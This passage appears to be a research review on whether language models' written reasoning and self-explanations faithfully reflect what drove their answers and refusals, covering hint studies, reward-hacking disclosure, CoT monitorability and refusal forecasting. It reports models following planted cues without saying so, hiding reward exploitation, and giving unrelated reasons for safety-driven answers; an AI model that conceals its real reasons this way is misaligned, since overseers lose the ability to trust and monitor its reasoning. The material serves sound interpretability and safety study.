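Some evidence suggests that these models decide on an answer before they write their reasons. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after every sentence of reasoning and made them answer immediately. Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

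The 32% is an average over very different tasks. With brief flips smoothed out, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on about 1% of questions about which tool to use, 33% of multiple-choice questions and 77% of maths problems. So of these tasks, we would least expect reasoning to matter in tool choice, which Esakkiraja and colleagues also studied. Datta and colleagues didn't test refusals, so it is unclear how those compare.

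If a model changed its answer once, at a random point, half the text would follow the change on average. In the maths problems, Qwen3-4B changed its answer about seven times per problem and still wrote 43% of its reasoning after the last change, whereas seven randomly timed changes would leave about an eighth. Answers therefore seem to settle early, but nobody can tell which change is the last until the reasoning is over. The remaining text might have checked the answer and could have overturned it, so it wasn't necessarily wasted.

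Early prediction is even weaker evidence. Suppose a probe detects that the cabinet request mentions a lock, and such requests usually lead the model to write about theft and then refuse. The probe could predict the refusal very well even if the writing caused it. The probes' accuracy also dipped early in the reasoning before recovering, and the decision they predicted at the start matched the one they predicted at the end in only a little over 80% of cases.

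The steering results have a similar gap. A flipped decision doesn't show that the early state fixed the outcome, because Esakkiraja and colleagues computed their vector from activations before the reasoning but also added it while the model was writing. Qwen3-4B's decisions were easier to flip with reasoning on, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the text had no effect. The text may have carried the effect forward, or the steering may have had more tokens to act on.

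A model can also settle on an answer early and still change it because of the reasoning it writes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* covers five models without special training for reasoning. On a task about spotting anachronisms, probes could predict the models' answers almost perfectly before they wrote any reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with dots rarely changed the answer, so the models didn't need it. But replacing it with reasoning that contained a mistake changed more than half of the answers in every model.

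The early probes did worst on logic puzzles, where written reasoning helped most. Written reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the puzzles from 65% to 90% but made almost no difference on the anachronism questions. This suggests the models worked out many of the logic answers while writing. In the one reasoning model tested, probes had some success at predicting the answer, but steering rarely changed it.

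Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how the influence of a model's written reasoning on its answer depends on the problem's difficulty. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. Sometimes the model carried on as if the error weren't there, and sometimes it openly corrected the error. The table shows how often the error led it to a wrong answer.

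| Benchmark | Gemma 2 9B's usual accuracy | Gemma 2 9B followed the error | Llama 3.1 8B followed the error | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

The written reasoning influenced Gemma's and Llama's answers more on harder problems. Difficulty mattered much more than the kind of error. Altering a number misled Gemma in 3.9% of cases in school maths and in 64.5% on a set of harder arithmetic problems. The errors mostly didn't mislead the reasoning model, and its results followed difficulty less closely.

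Human annotators checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations and found that the model followed the error in 0%, 15% and 24% of cases on the three benchmarks, a smaller rise than automatic scoring had shown. Much of the difference on the hardest benchmark came from answers that the automatic scoring had wrongly marked as mistakes.

Jia and Mu note that their test measures whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it reports the computation that produced the answer. A model might add up a bill internally and then write out an accurate account of the same steps, in which case corrupting the account would not change the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a related proposal by Levy and colleagues that written reasoning stores intermediate results outside the model. On that view, the text can be essential to the answer and still explain it poorly to a reader.

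If refusals follow the same pattern, a model should rely on its reasoning least when a request is plainly harmful and most when it's borderline, like the cabinet request. To test this, an experimenter could take one run of the cabinet request that ended in refusal and one that ended in help, then keep the reasoning from the first and patch in the early activations from the second. If the model still refuses, the written reasoning probably determines its answer. If it helps, the early activations mattered more than the written reasoning.

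### What the reasoning leaves out

To test whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced it, researchers put a cue, usually called a hint, in the prompt and check whether it appears in the reasoning. Turpin and colleagues established the method in 2023. Some of their prompts attributed an answer to an authority figure, and others used the position of the right answers as a cue. Models followed these cues without mentioning them. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this rules out a simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

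Chen and colleagues ran the best-known version, the subject of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They first put a multiple-choice question to a model without a cue, then again with a cue pointing to one of the options. If the model switched to that option, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the cue:

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switched to the cued option and acknowledged the cue}}{\text{switched to the cued option}}$$

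If 30 answers out of 100 switch and the reasoning acknowledges the cue in 12 of those 30, the acknowledgement rate is 40%. Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that omitted the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it.

Newer results for open-weight models are higher and vary a lot. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 reasoning models 498 questions with six kinds of cue that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer after a cue written into the prompt. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the cue in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to the number of parameters a model used.

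The rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young also used a method that first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and then sent only the unclear cases to three other judge models.

| Cue | Claude Sonnet 4's rate | Second method's rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
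| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is widest in the professor case. A model might write that the professor favours B, say it will work through the problem itself, and then arrive at B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor. Sonnet had to judge whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion, which is closer to what a user would want to know. Similarly, in the cabinet case, mentioning a lock in the reasoning is not the same as acknowledging that the word "lock" changed the outcome.

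In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 had an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% by Sonnet's judgement, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young used more explicit cues and a broader criterion for acknowledgement, and the company serving the model may also have updated it. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that the model became more honest.

A user who sees only the final answer learns much less. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with each cue, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed one:

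| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |

GPT-OSS-120B was the extreme case. Its reasoning contained such words 93% of the time and its final answers never did.

*Lie to Me* describes this gap as models recognising a cue and then suppressing it, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The prompts told the models to select exactly one answer, so a short reply with no explanation was reasonable. The word lists also included "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can easily appear in long reasoning unrelated to the cue, so some of the 55.4% could be accidental matches. Asking the models to explain their choice in the final answer would give a fairer comparison.

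Even so, someone reading a refusal may not see every consideration the model wrote in its reasoning. For example, a model could write in its reasoning that the user seems suspicious, then reply only that it can't help with locks.

Training can widen the gap between what a model uses to reach an answer and what it writes in its reasoning. *Lie to Me* cites Chen and colleagues' finding that models that had learned to exploit flaws in their reward during reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model was trained on arithmetic problems with suggested answers, which were right in 75% of the examples. Using the suggestions helped the model earn reward, but disclosing them did not. It followed wrong suggestions more often as training went on, and rarely mentioned them.

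Cornish and Rogers, whom Young also cites, found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The model may mention harmful hints because it is pointing out a problem, which helpful hints don't present. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that part of the apparent unfaithfulness in such tests is incompleteness. Reasoning that discusses the risk of theft but leaves out the word "lock" could describe one influence accurately and omit another.

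Hint tests also produce fewer usable cases when models rarely follow the hints. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used planted clues much less often than earlier models, which made the company's existing tests less informative. If only ten of 500 answers change when a hint is added, the acknowledgement rate is based on ten cases. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes that such tests have become useless, and uses a professor's suggested answer as its example.

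### Informative despite the omissions

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, replied in 2025 that a model's reasoning can be highly informative even when it leaves things out. Its researchers gave models questions they could not feasibly answer without a clue. If a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use, according to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025).

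The argument depends on how much reasoning a cue requires. "The answer is D" requires almost none, so a model can use it without writing anything down. A harder cue might define the answer as the remainder when 17 × 23 is divided by 4, counting A as 0. The product is 391 and the remainder is 3, so the answer is again D. A model that can't do this calculation internally has to write out the steps, and anyone reading them can see where the answer came from.

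A reply on LessWrong to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* makes the same point about safety. Chen and colleagues' cues were so easy to use that a model's failure to mention them in its reasoning reveals little about harder cases, such as working out how to deceive its trainers. Such a plan would take many steps, and the model would probably have to write down at least some of them.

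*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reran an earlier test by Emmons and colleagues on eleven models. For simple cues, a judge model looked for any sign that the reasoning relied on the supplied answer. For complex cues, it checked whether the reasoning showed the steps of the computation. As in the earlier test, the reasoning remained informative across the models when the cue required computation.

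This supports METR's position but also limits it, because whether a cue is complex depends on the model. A stronger model can do more without writing out its reasoning. Jia and Mu's results fit this, since Gemma's answers depended least on its written reasoning when the problems were easiest for it. As models improve, more things could influence their answers without leaving a trace in the text.

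METR's result also concerns what a monitor can detect, but users expect more than that from an explanation. A monitor that knows about the clue can infer from a few lines of arithmetic that the model used it, even if the model never said so. A reader who didn't know about the clue might see only arithmetic.

This reassurance is weakest for refusals triggered by simple cues, where it would be most useful. A model needs no multi-step reasoning to react to the words "open" and "lock", so it could refuse because of them and write only about theft. An experiment could compare simple cues with ones that require reasoning by adding each kind to the cabinet request. One version would include a note that the user's account had been flagged. Another would include a rule forbidding help once a lease had expired, and the model would have to work out the expiry date from the details provided. If METR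 is right, the model should nearly always reveal in its reasoning when the lease caused the refusal, but it could leave out the flagged account.

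## Tests of the reasons a model gives afterwards

Most tests of later explanations use the model's stated reason to predict how it will respond to a changed input. If the model refused the cabinet request for lack of proof, as it said, then adding the proof and asking again in a new conversation should change the outcome.

The prediction can fail even when the reason is true. Suppose the missing proof and the risk of theft were each enough to cause a refusal. Adding proof would then change nothing, although the model had named a real cause. The prediction can also come true when the reason is false, because a message with a lease attached is longer and more formal, and either change might persuade the model. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) questions whether such tests measure faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with each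 other, and a model can be consistent without describing its own processing correctly.

### Changing the input

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the test, which searched for words that would change a model's answer when inserted into the question. In one item, the model had to compare a description of a musician in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit". It answered that the description neither supported nor contradicted the sentence. When the researchers changed the sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model answered that the two contradicted each other. Its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the word "blue", which had changed the answer.

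Atanasova and colleagues' models, all based on the small T5-base, failed in this way on up to 37%, 52% and 59% of items in three datasets. The researchers warn that these figures don't estimate overall unfaithfulness, partly because the figures depend on how well the search finds such words.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) made more natural edits by changing whole concepts. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

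The same researchers also found explanations from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that hid the influence of safety measures. The models were answering multiple-choice questions about social bias, so these weren't refusals like the cabinet one. Of the results here, though, this one comes closest to such a refusal, and it suggests that a model could act on its safety training and then give another reason.

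A model's explanation can also cite something that made no difference to its answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) told models to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information they had relied on. When a model gave the answer a user had suggested, the researchers asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the same answer came back at most once, and as making no difference if it came back at least three times.

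Nine of eleven frontier models credited influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of them, but also 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%. Zhou and colleagues therefore average the share of influential suggestions that a model credits and the share of irrelevant ones that it doesn't. GPT-5 mini scored (0.71 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.53, compared with 0.50 for guessing, and none of the eleven scored above 0.66.

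### Asking the model what would change its answer

An experimenter can also let the model choose the edit. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models predict, for example, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Each model then had to change the details so that it would have answered differently. The researchers tested each edit in a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer may stick to it.

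The edits usually worked, but they were far bigger than necessary. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house the experiment allowed in 46% of cases, which shows only that o3 predicts high prices for very large houses. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often made changes that were too small. On a task about people's incomes, the share of edits that changed the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three tasks, the models found the true smallest change about 15% of the time.

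Unstable answers explain little of this. When the researchers reworded the question in the income task, 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits still failed in all 50 versions. In the cabinet example, the equivalent of the mansion would be "I'd help if you were a locksmith with a court order and the owner were standing next to you." This could well be true, but it would tell the office worker almost nothing about what was missing.

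Larger models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that their edits more often change their own decisions. It also found that asking for human-like rationales made the edits smaller and closer to what people would choose, but less faithful.

### Explanations that help an observer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give the best evidence that self-explanations carry real information. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted how it would answer a similar question about a real case that differed in one or two details, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

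$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%, because they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Any sensible account of heart disease might help a predictor, so the researchers also replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could also supply, and a small part seems to depend on the explanation coming from the model itself.

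Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men.

Some failures reflect randomness in the answers rather than bad explanations. For Qwen3-32B, someone who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 78%, compared with the 36% achieved with the model's explanations. The models explained themselves before answering in some cases and afterwards in others, so the result covers both kinds of explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested explanations written after the answer, with human readers as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe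 its findings as positive too.

These scores average over thousands of cases. An office worker who wants to know why one request failed needs a test of one reason.

### Supplying the fact the model said was missing

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had models answer questions by choosing between short profiles of films or people. The models then said which candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. Rastogi tested individual reasons by supplying what the models had said was missing.

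One question was which of two films, *The Hole* or *Nootrukku Nooru*, had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B was given six profiles and chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. According to its explanation, it had ruled out another film, *The Hole in the Wall*, because the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence to that profile, adapted from another film's, saying that the director had died in 2010. The sentence was false of *The Hole in the Wall*, but the model's only stated objection was that the information was missing.

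Adding any sentence might disturb the model, so there were two controls. One was an irrelevant sentence of similar length, about a season of Chilean football. The other was to put both sentences into the profile of a film the model hadn't mentioned, *The Subterraneans*. Each time, the model answered in a new conversation without seeing its earlier complaint:

| Added sentence | In the profile of the film it ruled out | In the profile of a film it hadn't mentioned |
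|---|---|---|
| The director's death | Switched to *The Hole in the Wall* | Kept its answer |
| Chilean football | Kept its answer | Kept its answer |

With no edit, the model also repeated its original answer, so the missing date did seem to matter, as the model had said. The missing date was still a bad reason, because the question wasn't about *The Hole in the Wall*, and a date of death shouldn't have made that film the answer.

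The results were mixed across many questions. Part A of the experiment used three models and four candidates per question, Part B used three other models, and Part C used the same models as Part A but with six candidates. In each cell below, the first number is how many questions had the choice move to the edited candidate only after the first edit, and the second is how many had it move only after the second edit. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second.

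| Edits compared | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact vs irrelevant sentence, both at the rejected candidate | 25 vs 7 (3.57)* | 10 vs 6 (1.67) | 32 vs 15 (2.13) |
| Missing fact vs irrelevant sentence, both at the unmentioned candidate | 17 vs 6 (2.83) | 13 vs 4 (3.25) | 22 vs 5 (4.40)* |
| Missing fact at the rejected vs the unmentioned candidate | 34 vs 18 (1.89) | 15 vs 18 (0.83) | 51 vs 25 (2.04)* |
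| Irrelevant sentence at the rejected vs the unmentioned candidate | 19 vs 9 (2.11) | 11 vs 9 (1.22) | 36 vs 9 (4.00)* |

\* Still significant after correction for all twelve comparisons.

The ratio of 3.57 in Part A is the best evidence that the stated reasons mattered, and it holds when any one of the three models is left out. But the ratio comes from a net difference of 18 questions out of about 380, or roughly 5%. The result didn't replicate in Part B, which may have been too small to detect the effect. The inserted facts also read more naturally than the irrelevant sentences. Among the third of questions where the two were closest in fluency, the ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant.

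The strongest result came from an irrelevant sentence. In Part C, adding it for the rejected candidate changed the model's choice four times as often as adding it for the unmentioned one. The rejected candidate may have been the runner-up, so any change involving it was more likely to alter the choice. An experimenter who only added the missing fact and saw the model switch would have wrongly attributed some of this effect to the reason.

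About 32% of the model's specific complaints were false, because the profile did contain what the model said was missing. The main experiment excluded these complaints, since there was no missing information to supply. Even for the true complaints, Rastogi concludes that nobody knows whether the stated reason caused the original choice. Asking the model again produces a second decision, which may have different causes from the first.

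### A planted expert opinion

An experimenter who plants the cause of a model's answer knows that cause without relying on the model's explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) put a sentence before each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had concluded the answer was a particular option, which was always wrong. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The experimenter then asked the model why it had chosen it.

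| Model | Rise in the wrong answer | Explanations crediting the expert | When the model had followed the expert | When it hadn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% | 1.84% | 1.12% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% | 0.53% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% | 3.12% | 16.70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.7 points | 1.37% | – | – |

In three of the four models, at most 1.8% of explanations credited the expert. Qwen3-8B's rate was higher, largely because of cases where it hadn't followed the expert. The question was always about the expert's option, so in those cases the model had to justify an answer it hadn't chosen.

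The rates may be somewhat low because each explanation was limited to 48 tokens, a sentence or two. A hand check found eight mentions that the automatic count had missed, and seven of them were cut off just before the word for the expert. Longer explanations might have included more mentions, but most would probably still not have credited the expert.

The omissions don't show what happened inside the model. It may have made up a reason from the question and the answer alone, or the expert's opinion may have influenced the explanation without appearing in it. Eftekharizadeh looked for evidence of this influence in the model's activations, using three common methods, and paired each with a control for a more mundane explanation of the same result.

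| Method | Result that looks like evidence | What else could produce it | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A few components carry most of the opinion's effect on the explanation | Those components matter for writing any text | Random components of the same kind in the same layers |
| Transport | Patching activations from the answering run into the explaining run changes the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run where the expert named another option |
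| Recovery | A direction reveals which option the expert named, and changing it affects the explanation | The information is present but unused, and the fitting method finds directions that have some effect anyway | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels |

On one set of questions, the 24 components of Qwen3-1.7B ranked most important by attribution accounted for 2.42 times as much of the effect as matched random components. On a separate set, the figure was 1.85, below the threshold of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had fixed in advance.

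Transport and recovery are measured by how far an intervention shifts the probabilities for the first word of the explanation. A score of 1 means it shifts them as far as actually changing the expert's recommendation does. Patching scored 0.194 with activations from a run with the original recommendation and 0.189 with activations from a run with a different one, so the shift was almost the same whatever the expert had recommended. The shift came from activations being inserted at the wrong token positions, and after a correction the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

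The recovery results looked the most promising. In the three main models, the fitted directions accounted for 94% to 97% of the change in activations when the expert named a different option. Erasing the direction in Llama 3.2 3B shifted the explanation by only 0.0028, but this was the largest effect of its kind in the study and clearly exceeded the effect of a random direction with typical geometry.

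Eftekharizadeh then repeated the fitting with scrambled labels, so that the resulting direction carried no information about which option the expert had named. The test compares the two effects:

$$R = \frac{|\text{effect of the scrambled-label direction}|}{|\text{effect of the real direction}|}$$

To pass, $R$ had to be reliably below 0.5, but it was between 0.61 and 0.76, so most of the effect didn't depend on what the expert had said. The edits were of similar size, so a difference in size doesn't explain this result. The result would have looked like a success if the random direction had been the only control. Qwen3-1.7B showed no measurable effect, and Qwen3-8B's was about 0.01% of the effect of changing the recommendation.

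Llama 3.2 1B passed one version of the test, which replaced the signal for the expert's recommendation with the signal for another option instead of erasing it. The effect was 0.0005, and the controls reproduced at most 23% of it. However, the real edits were about three times as large as the scrambled-label controls and twelve times as large as the random ones, so their size could explain the difference. Changing the recommendation also made the expert disagree with the answer the model was explaining, and the model may have responded to that disagreement.

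A failed test here means that access is "not established". It doesn't rule access out, because each intervention covered only particular components, or one direction at one position. The model could still use the expert's opinion through other positions, or in a form that no single direction captures. Even a clear pass would need careful interpretation, because the sentence about the expert stayed in the prompt and the model could have reread it.

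### The same tests for the cabinet

Suppose the user asks how to open the filing cabinet and a locked desk. The model refuses both requests, but the only reason it gives is that it can't confirm who owns the cabinet. Following Rastogi, an experimenter could write one version of the prompt with an added sentence saying that the lease lists the cabinet as the user's property, and another with an equally long and natural sentence saying that the cabinet is grey and stands by the window. Two more versions would say the same things about the desk.

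If the model helps with the cabinet in 20% of runs without an edit, 25% with the sentence about its colour and 60% with the one about the lease, the lease accounts for 35 points of the increase rather than 40, because the colour sentence also adds 5. If the lease sentence raises the rate just as much for the desk, the model is probably responding to ownership in general, or perhaps to official-sounding details. Testing a sentence about a lease for another building would help distinguish these two explanations.

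An experimenter could adapt Eftekharizadeh's design by adding a sentence saying that a locksmith had reviewed the request and advised against answering. They would measure how much this raised the refusal rate, then ask the model why it had refused and count how often it mentioned the locksmith. Only real refusals should count, so that the model is never asked to explain one it didn't make.

For the internal test, some versions would replace the locksmith with a police officer who gives the same advice. Both reviewers would then agree with the refusal, which avoids the problem in the original design. The experimenter would fit a direction that separates the two reviewers, replace one reviewer's signal with the other's, and check whether the explanation shifts to match. Making edits of the same size along a direction fitted to scrambled labels would show how much of the shift was unrelated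 to the reviewer's identity. The experiment would test only whether the reviewer's identity affects the explanation, so the advice would need a separate test.

### Why refusals are harder to score

A program can misread a model's multiple-choice answer, even though the answer is only a letter. In 17% of the responses where its output could be checked, Rastogi's original program for reading answers returned the option that the model had just rejected. With that error, six of the twelve comparisons would have looked significant instead of four.

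Annotators often disagree about partial refusals, such as a reply that refuses to explain lock-picking but suggests asking the building manager for a spare key to the cabinet. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 97% of refusals, 79% of compliant answers and 49% of partial refusals. Annotators who checked the refusal classifier used by Joad and colleagues disagreed on about 11% of responses, mostly ones that gave partial help or asked for clarification.

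Automatic judges can add a consistent bias. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), two people agreed almost perfectly on whether a model had complied (a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Their kappas with the AI judge were only 0.60 and 0.63. In most disagreements, the judge classed the reply as deflecting the request and the people classed it as complying.

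That kind of bias could hide the effect the experimenter is looking for. If proof of ownership turns flat refusals into cautious partial help, but the judge doesn't count such replies as help, the proof will appear to have made no difference. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the model's stated reason was false.

Refusals also vary from run to run. Rastogi's models repeated their original choice in all 1,264 unedited checks when they always picked the most likely token. But with the same setting, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that models switched between refusing and complying on 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model, though some of those switches were errors by the judge. The range rose to 12% to 24% at a common setting for random sampling. Borderline prompts were the least stable, and the cabinet request was designed to be borderline.

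Herrewijnen and colleagues note that asking a model for an explanation can change its answer. The experimenter should therefore ask for one after the refusal, not in the original prompt. The experimenter could run each version of the prompt many times, then have people who don't know which sentence was added score how much usable help each reply contains, instead of sorting replies into refusals and answers.

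## Tests of whether a model can predict its own refusals

An experimenter can also question a model before it refuses, by showing it a request and asking whether it would help. The model's prediction is easier to check than the reason it gives for a refusal, because the experimenter only has to send the request and see what happens. It's harder to tell whether a correct prediction draws on any information the model has about itself.

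### Forecast first, then send the request

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested four models on 300 requests, 30 on each of ten topics such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. For each topic, five requests were clearly safe, five edgy but harmless, ten borderline, five likely harmful and five clearly harmful. Each request had two paraphrases, which gave about 900 forecasts per model.

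In one conversation, the model read the request in quotation marks, predicted whether it would refuse, and rated its confidence and the request's harmfulness from 1 to 5. In a new conversation, it received the request directly. An automatic classifier sorted the replies into full refusals, partial refusals, partial compliance and full compliance, and the main analysis counted the first two as refusals.

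The table shows how often the forecasts were right, overall and by how often the model refused the different wordings of a request.

| Model | All requests | Refused 0–20% of the time | 20–40% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 93.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 96.4% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 95.8% |
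| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 68.7% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 98.9% |

Accuracy fell sharply on requests that the models refused inconsistently. Each request had three wordings, and a model usually refused one or two of them in these cases. Predicting the more common outcome for all three wordings would be right 67% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did about that well. The Claude models did somewhat better, so they may have been able to predict to some extent which wording would change the outcome, but each made only about 100 such forecasts.

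Gondil also found almost no requests that a model refused about half the time, and concluded that model behaviour is rarely ambiguous. But with only three replies per request, the measured refusal rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the study could hardly have found any such requests.

The models' confidence was useful in some cases. Calibration error, the average gap between how sure a model is and how often it is right, was 0.017 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.048 for Sonnet 4, 0.095 for GPT-5.2 and 0.216 for Llama. Sonnet 4.5 gave its top confidence rating to 85% of its forecasts and was right on 98.3% of those, which implies it was right on about 80% of the rest. A company could send those less certain cases to a person. That wouldn't work for Llama, which was right on only 76.3% of its most confident forecasts, a lower rate than its overall accuracy.

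### Sensitivity and bias

A model can be bad at forecasting because it can't tell which requests it will refuse, or because it says "refuse" too readily. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these problems. It uses the hit rate $H$, the share of refused requests for which the model had predicted refusal, and the false alarm rate $F$, the share of answered requests for which it had also predicted refusal. Sensitivity $d'$ and bias $c$ are

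$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A model that can't tell the two kinds of request apart has a $d'$ of 0. A negative $c$ means that it leans toward predicting refusal.

Llama had a $d'$ of 3.29 and a $c$ of −0.86. Solving the two equations for the rates gives

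$$z(H) = \frac{d'}{2} - c = 1.645 + 0.86 = 2.505 \quad\Rightarrow\quad H \approx 99\%$$

$$z(F) = -\frac{d'}{2} - c = -1.645 + 0.86 = -0.785 \quad\Rightarrow\quad F \approx 22\%$$

Llama predicted nearly all of its refusals, but it also wrongly predicted refusal for about 22% of the requests it answered. Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same sensitivity, at 3.25, but a $c$ of +0.33. It predicted about 90% of its refusals and wrongly predicted refusal for about 3% of the requests it answered.

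Gondil also reports that sensitivity is 40% to 75% lower on inconsistently refused requests than on clear cases. This comparison isn't sound, because a group of requests that the model always answers contains no refusals to detect. The study's correction for extreme values then sets the hit rate to 50%. For GPT-5.2, that hit rate and a false alarm rate of 3.6% give a $d'$ of about 1.8, close to the published 1.78. Accuracy does fall on inconsistently refused requests, but the study has no measured baseline for the drop in sensitivity.

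### What a forecaster could score without self-knowledge

The models answered most of the requests, so a forecaster who always predicted an answer would often be right. Gondil doesn't report that forecaster's score, but readers can infer it from the other figures.

| Model | $d'$ | $c$ | Accuracy | Always predicting help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% | about 73% |
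| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% | about 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% | about 60% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% | about 92%, or about 60% |

The first three models clearly beat this baseline. Llama's figures are inconsistent, and whether it also beat the baseline depends on which are right. Its $d'$, $c$ and accuracy together imply that it refused only about 8% of requests, in which case always predicting help would have been much more accurate than its own predictions. Its accuracies in the earlier table imply that it refused roughly 40%. The Llama calculation is therefore more useful as an example of the method than as evidence about the model.

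Beating that baseline doesn't require self-knowledge. One model, apparently Sonnet 4 judging by its totals, refused 0.3% of the borderline requests and 57% of the likely harmful ones. If it also refused all the clearly harmful requests and none of the safer ones, then predicting refusal for the top two harm levels and help for everything else would be right about 93% of the time. That equals Sonnet 4's accuracy at predicting its own refusals and is close to Sonnet 4.5's. The rule benefits from a cutoff chosen after seeing the refusals, but it uses only the harm labels the experimenter assigned beforehand.

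The main results don't include an outside forecaster, such as GPT-5.2 predicting what Sonnet 4.5 will do. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) shows that outside prediction can have some success. It trained a classifier to predict ChatGPT's refusals from the question alone, and the classifier was right on 76% of 985 questions. This figure can't be compared with 95.7%, because the questions were different and the classifier was much simpler than a current model.

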